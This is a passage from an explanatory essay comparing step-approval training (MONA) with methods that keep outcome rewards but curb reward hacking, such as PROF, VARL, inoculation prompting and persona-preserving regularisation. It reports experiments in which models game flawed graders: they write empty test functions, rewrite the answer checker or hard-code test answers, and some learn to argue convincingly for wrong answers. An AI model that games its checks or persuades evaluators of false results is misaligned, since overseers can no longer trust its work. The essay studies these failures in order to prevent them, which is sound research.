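Byrnes settled on a stricter version. The AI thinks in a sealed environment, perhaps with a stored copy of the internet, and must propose any action in the outside world as a separate step. The auditors judge some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and each update applies only to what the AI has done since its previous proposal. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem that training could accidentally reward small bad acts until they grow into large ones. The scheme isn't meant to stop an AI that behaves well throughout training and then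 turns on its developers.

The two still disagree about how much this achieves, and neither had experiments to settle the question. Karnofsky thinks dangerous goals are noticeably less likely if training never rewards the pursuit of unintended outcomes, even when the AI learns entirely by reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects powerful AI to depend heavily on reinforcement learning, and considers misdirected goals a massive problem with or without step approval.

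Byrnes also warned that the critique might not apply to language models, which in 2023 learned mostly by imitating text. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of their training, which makes the critique more relevant. But today's models write out much of their reasoning, so overseers can see more than the ones in the lidar example could. They can read that reasoning without rewarding it, although they can't be sure it is complete.

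### Move 37

Step approval can also rule out methods better than any the overseer would think of. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win. Byrnes uses the move as the standard example of an effective action taken for reasons people can't follow. If AlphaGo had learned from the commentators' opinions of each move, training would have discouraged this one.

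An expert with a few hours and a strong program to play out the possible continuations might have seen that the move led to good positions and approved it. But the approval would then depend on simulated results, which brings back the risk of rewarding exploits. This matters little in Go, because a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one. In a simulated economy, however, an agent might do well by exploiting errors in the simulation.

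Go is therefore a slightly misleading test case. The result of a game is exact and arrives quickly, so a developer can safely train on it without step approval. In the difficult cases, the overseer doesn't understand a plan and can't check its result, so a brilliant plan and a harmful one may look the same. MONA's designers accept losing the brilliant plans to avoid the harmful ones, at least for systems far more capable than people.

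Explanations can recover some of what step approval loses. People can often follow a proof they could never have found, and an agent could similarly help them understand an unusual proposal by explaining it. But relying on explanations also rewards the agent for being persuasive, and the small models in the 2024 study of human evaluators learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

### The cost in ordinary work

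Byrnes argues that even routine projects would suffer, because the auditor knows less about the project than the AI does. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor would have to understand much of the design to know that.

The AI gains nothing if the aeroplane flies, and it optimises only for how its next step will look. The auditor therefore needs to do more than recognise a good proposal: they have to pick the useful question out of a thousand or a million that sound just as sensible. In the limit, auditing the project takes as much work as doing it.

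Requests for information are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225, but it may already know the rules. An auditor who can't tell what the AI knows can only reward requests that sound useful.

Byrnes doubts that an AI trained with step approval could achieve anything significant. The MONA experiments don't support such a strong conclusion, since agents trained with MONA wrote better programs than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But those tasks had only two steps, so the overseer could miss very little context.

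Heath's reproduction of MONA, published in March 2026, comes closest to measuring the cost. It uses the grid task in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. Heath replaced the original approval, calculated from a policy known to behave well, with the difference between the outputs of two small classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to the exploit.

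| Training | Episodes with the exploit | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA removed the exploit with both calculated and learned approval. Calculated approval barely reduced task performance, but with learned approval the agent did the task properly only about one time in eight.

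The comparison isn't fair to learned approval, though. The first two rows come from the original researchers' released data, which covers runs of about a million training steps. Heath's best run had 1,536 steps, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task, or it might have brought the exploit back. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. So the result suggests that good approval is hard to learn, but it doesn't establish that learned approval is safe or that the loss of capability is permanent.

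### Why developers prefer outcomes

In 2023, step supervision did not seem to reduce performance. On competition mathematics, Lightman and colleagues' step-trained grader outperformed their answer-trained one, and its lead grew as the two had more solutions to choose from. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and here the safer method performed better. OpenAI hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt step supervision.

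But the model that wrote those solutions never had a chance to adapt to the grader, unlike the policies that learned to give empty replies. Step supervision also needed many human labels, and the industry followed DeepSeek, whose fixed rules needed none for R1-Zero's reasoning.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, call outcome-based training an attractor, meaning that developers who adopt it will find it hard to leave. A developer can start with a system made of separate, understandable parts, but training them all together on a single measure of success will almost always improve the system's score, and the parts then lose their clear roles. By 2022, computer vision and language processing had both moved to this kind of training, and the leading laboratories already had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps.

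Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that process-based systems could be an attractor too, because such a system might check every proposed change to itself and reject those that made its parts harder to understand. They admitted that this attractor looked much weaker. A reader of their essay asked why people under pressure to improve a system's results would add such a check. The reader put more hope in economics, because a company can reuse a general vision module in many products and spread the cost of training it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, if somebody had worked out how by then.

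Some evidence still suggests that rewarding steps improves performance. *ScalePRM* reports that training with a version of its reward that took steps into account beat training on known correct answers on every benchmark it used. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school word problems. It got 63.7% of the test problems right when they rewarded only its steps, and 53.8% when they rewarded only its answers.

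However, their step reward was based on the share of the model's calculations that matched a worked solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps, rather than on approval. A developer needs a worked solution for every problem, and these solutions normally end with the answer, so the reward also includes some information about the outcome. The model's reasoning got no better by the paper's own measure, either. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. The step-trained model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves.

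All of these successes involve small models and mathematics. Where a reliable automatic check exists, outcome rewards are also simpler to use and cheaper to scale, so a developer would need a strong reason to give them up.

### What defeats the restriction and what only adds to its price

Premise 5 says that only accepted methods earn reward. This offers little protection if the overseer is a model that accepts an empty reply, and the premise fails for any grader that a model can learn to exploit during training. It also fails in the case of the hacked textbook, where the auditor accepted the proposal without knowing about the method behind it. A stronger overseer and a sealed environment can fix these failures in principle, but developers would have to show that the fixes hold for each system they train.

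Neither repair resolves Byrnes's worry about hidden goals. The worry is compatible with the premise, which concerns only what earns reward, but it defeats the broader claim that an AI trained on approved steps will pursue only approved goals.

In the cases of Move 37 and the auditor who lacks context, step approval still limits a model to approved methods, but it sacrifices performance. Competition makes that a greater disadvantage, and a company that returns to outcome rewards to keep up with its rivals loses the restriction altogether. The disadvantage is greatest for tasks where an exact check lets a rival train on results, and smallest for work such as long-range forecasting, where nobody has results to train on.

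## Keeping outcome rewards while narrowing the methods

A developer who gives up step approval can keep the outcome reward but change which passing responses earn it, which ones the model learns from, or what it learns from them. Each change weakens one of the first four premises of the argument against outcome rewards. For instance, locking the grading files weakens premise 4 by blocking an exploit. Yu and colleagues' extra reward for informative reasoning weakens premise 2, because passing responses no longer all get the same score.

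### Paying only for verified reasoning

Another way to attack premise 2 is to reward a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their December 2025 study of how pretraining, an intermediate stage of text training and reinforcement learning interact. A program generated their arithmetic problems from a map of which quantities depend on which, so a second program could check that each step of a model's solution used the right inputs and got the right value.

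They combined the two kinds of reward as

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv

where R_out is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R_pv is the share of steps that are correct, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.2, a correct answer with half its steps wrong earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A wrong answer with 90% of its steps right earns 0.72, so the sounder attempt gets more even though it fails. In a stricter version, a correct answer earns 1 if every step is right, and everything else earns 0.

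The models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding step checks to the reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4% to 5% and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. The best blend had α at 0.2, and the strict version also improved results substantially. But the test counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so the gain may reflect better reasoning more than better answers.

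The strict version makes rewards rarer. Suppose 5% of a policy's attempts at a problem pass and half of those contain a wrong step, as Xie and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter model. The strict version then raises the chance that a group of sixteen attempts earns no reward from 44% to 67%. A blend avoids this by giving partial credit, but it also partly rewards passing attempts that contain wrong steps.

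These models had only 100 million parameters, and their step checker had the correct solution to every problem. Developers rarely have such a checker for real tasks, and a learned step grader is easier to exploit.

### Learning from only some of the successes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added a learned grader's average step scores to the outcome reward for mathematics problems. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when it trained on outcomes alone. Its responses also grew longer and more repetitive, much like the padded solutions in *ScalePRM*.

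Their alternative, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), leaves the reward alone and uses the step scores to decide which responses to train on. It works like this:

1. The policy writes, say, sixteen responses to a problem, and an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. A learned grader scores the steps, and PROF averages the scores for each response.
3. PROF keeps eight responses, with as even a split between right and wrong answers as possible. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest step scores.
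4. The policy trains on these eight with the ordinary outcome reward.

Premise 3, that training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, does not always hold under PROF, because PROF can discard a response that passes, and that response then has no effect on the policy. A high score from the step grader still makes PROF more likely to keep a response. But the response has to reach the right answer first, and once PROF has kept it, a higher step score does not increase its reward.

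The researchers sampled 2,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and had Claude check the reasoning. Of the correct responses, 26.28% contained flawed reasoning. The PROF filter discarded half of the correct responses, including 65.88% of the flawed ones, which reduced the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed responses.

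Accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 51.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.2% to 40.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a much smaller step grader, the larger model still reached 51.0%. PROF generates and scores responses that it then throws away, but it still outperformed ordinary GRPO when both used the same amount of compute.

The effect on reasoning was smaller. After training, 8% of correct test responses had flawed reasoning with ordinary GRPO and 6% with PROF. The 26% figure comes from a different set of responses, so it is only roughly comparable, but outcome training alone seems to have removed most of the flaws, as expected from Wen and colleagues' theorem.

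### Staying close to human methods

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use examples of good work instead of a step grader. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the policy's passing responses from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

R = pass × D

where "pass" is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. The policy does best when it passes in a way that looks like the demonstrations. Like the composite reward, this attacks premise 2.

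The two parts of the reward have to be multiplied. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheat that passes a D of 0.05 and an honest attempt that fails a D of 0.5. If the reward were pass + D, the cheat would earn 1.05 and the honest failure 0.5. With multiplication, the cheat earns 0.05, and an honest attempt that passes with a D of 0.5 earns ten times as much.

The team tested this on Countdown-Code, the number game in which a model can rewrite the function that checks its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated. A 3-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate them and then trained in one of several ways:

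- With the flawed outcome reward alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time.
- With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. This was close to the accuracy of a copy trained on the true reward.
- With the discriminator alone and no outcome reward, it rarely cheated but hardly improved.

Cheating began to spread under VARL at around update 30, then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign that an output came from the policy.

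It is surprising that the rate fell so far below the 10% in the demonstrations. For any feature of a response, an ideal discriminator gives

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

where ρ is how often the feature appears in the demonstrations and π is how often it appears in the policy's passing responses. If 90% of those responses cheat, a cheat gets 0.1 and an honest response 0.9. But if only 1% cheat, a cheat gets 0.91 and an honest response 0.48. A discriminator that could see only whether a response cheated would therefore push the rate back up towards 10%.

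The real discriminator received both files in full, so it may have learned to tell the small model's cheats from o4-mini's. It also kept training on a sample of older responses, including some from the burst of cheating. Either could explain the low rate, but VARL might not correct for bad demonstrations elsewhere.

The other two tasks used human demonstrations. In program repair, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with small edits like those people make. With the outcome reward alone, the model rewrote whole programs. In story writing, the reward was a judging model's preference. With that reward alone, more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Stories produced with VARL were closer to human ones and won almost as many comparisons as those produced with the reward alone.

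However, a method can resemble human work without having human approval, because people also take shortcuts. The discriminator would also flag a good method that no person would think of, like AlphaGo's Move 37. VARL can also be unstable. When the discriminator was given full stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short.

### Permitting the exploit during training

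Anthropic's 2025 experiment used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may cheat. The reward still strengthens cheating (premise 3), but the aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when asked to, rather than in general.

Two groups published the technique in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that prompt was removed, but often still in capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

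Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added a request for that kind of program to the training prompts. When tested without the request, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a copy trained without it. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

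Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning in Countdown-Code. Two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the extra line in their prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

The method has practical limits. Developers can only describe an exploit they already know about, and small changes in wording can affect how well the prompt works. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, a prompt beginning "Behave as if" worked much better than the same prompt beginning "Respond as if". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

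A more serious problem is that prompts other than the original can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. They then trained ten copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time with no system prompt, but nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some copies.

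The risk may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own responses and usually writes out its reasoning. In a different test, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When tested with the training prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after learning from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after learning from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But these experiments only imitated some features of reinforcement learning.

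Developers need a way to find such triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when its internal representation in the model is similar to the training prompt's. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than the similarity between the prompts' texts did.

Inoculation can also tie useful traits to the training prompt. The forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that varying the prompt's wording during training helped models show wanted traits without the prompt, but the unwanted traits also came back more strongly.

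### Preserving the original model's behaviour

*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, published in October 2026, starts from the idea that a language model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If training changes this character, what the model learns should spread widely. The researchers fine-tuned 120 models under different prompts and found that behaviour tended to spread more when the model represented the training prompt similarly to its default state.

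Their remedy, *persona-preserving regularisation*, trains the policy under one system prompt while penalising changes in how it behaves without one:

loss = RL loss (with the prompt) + 0.05 × KL(new model ‖ original model, without the prompt)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In this direction, it heavily penalises behaviour that the original model almost never produced. An exploit that goes from 0.1% to 50% of responses adds about 3.1 to the divergence, while an honest method that goes from 40% to 45% adds about 0.05. The penalty therefore counters premise 4 by keeping the policy from adopting rare exploits.

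The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself. It accepted the program if that function finished without an error, so an empty function was enough to pass.

| Training | Correct, with training prompt | Cheating, with training prompt | Correct, no system prompt | Cheating, no system prompt |
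|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a standard drift penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

The new penalty nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the accuracy gained under the training prompt. The standard penalty, which limits drift under the training prompt itself, also stopped the cheating but lost more than half of that gain. The accuracy figures have uncertainties of up to about 6 points, so the differences in cheating are much clearer than those in accuracy. Inoculation did far worse here than in Khalifa and colleagues' test, and its results varied a lot between runs.

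The standard penalty also failed in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where cheating stayed above 96%. Their penalty was at least five times weaker, but it also mattered that their model had already learned from demonstrations of cheating. It could therefore stay close to its original behaviour and still cheat.

Persona-preserving regularisation doesn't rule out an exploit under the training prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on examples of cheating, the penalty cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the model still cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt. They suspect the penalty worked better in reinforcement learning because it made the model less likely to try the exploit, so there was little cheating for the reward to reinforce. If so, the model might still find the exploit in a longer run.

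### What each method has to trust

One objection is that all of these methods need a reliable source of information about good or bad behaviour, so they move the problem of oversight without solving it.

| Method | Premise it attacks | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 2 | A checker that recognises correct steps |
| PROF | 3 | A reasonably good step grader |
| VARL | 2 | Demonstrations that mostly use endorsed methods |
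| Inoculation prompting | 3 | Knowledge of the exploit before training |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 4 | A starting model that rarely cheats |

The objection is right that the problem moves, but collecting honest repairs to ordinary programs is much easier than judging every action of a system that programs better than its overseers. The information can also be imperfect. VARL worked when some demonstrations were dishonest, and PROF worked with a weaker grader. Persona-preserving regularisation doesn't require the developer to know what the exploit is. Its reference is a frozen copy of the original model, so there is no judge that the policy could learn to persuade.

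At least at small scale, developers don't have to choose between rewarding outcomes and approving every step. VARL and persona-preserving regularisation kept most of the benefit of outcome training and removed nearly all the cheating. But both results come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, in environments with one blatant exploit. A discriminator can easily notice a rewritten checking function. PROF dealt with ordinary mathematical mistakes, which are harder to spot, and had much less effect on them. Of these methods, only inoculation prompting has a published test in a frontier developer's own training environments, and the model still cheated during training in that test.
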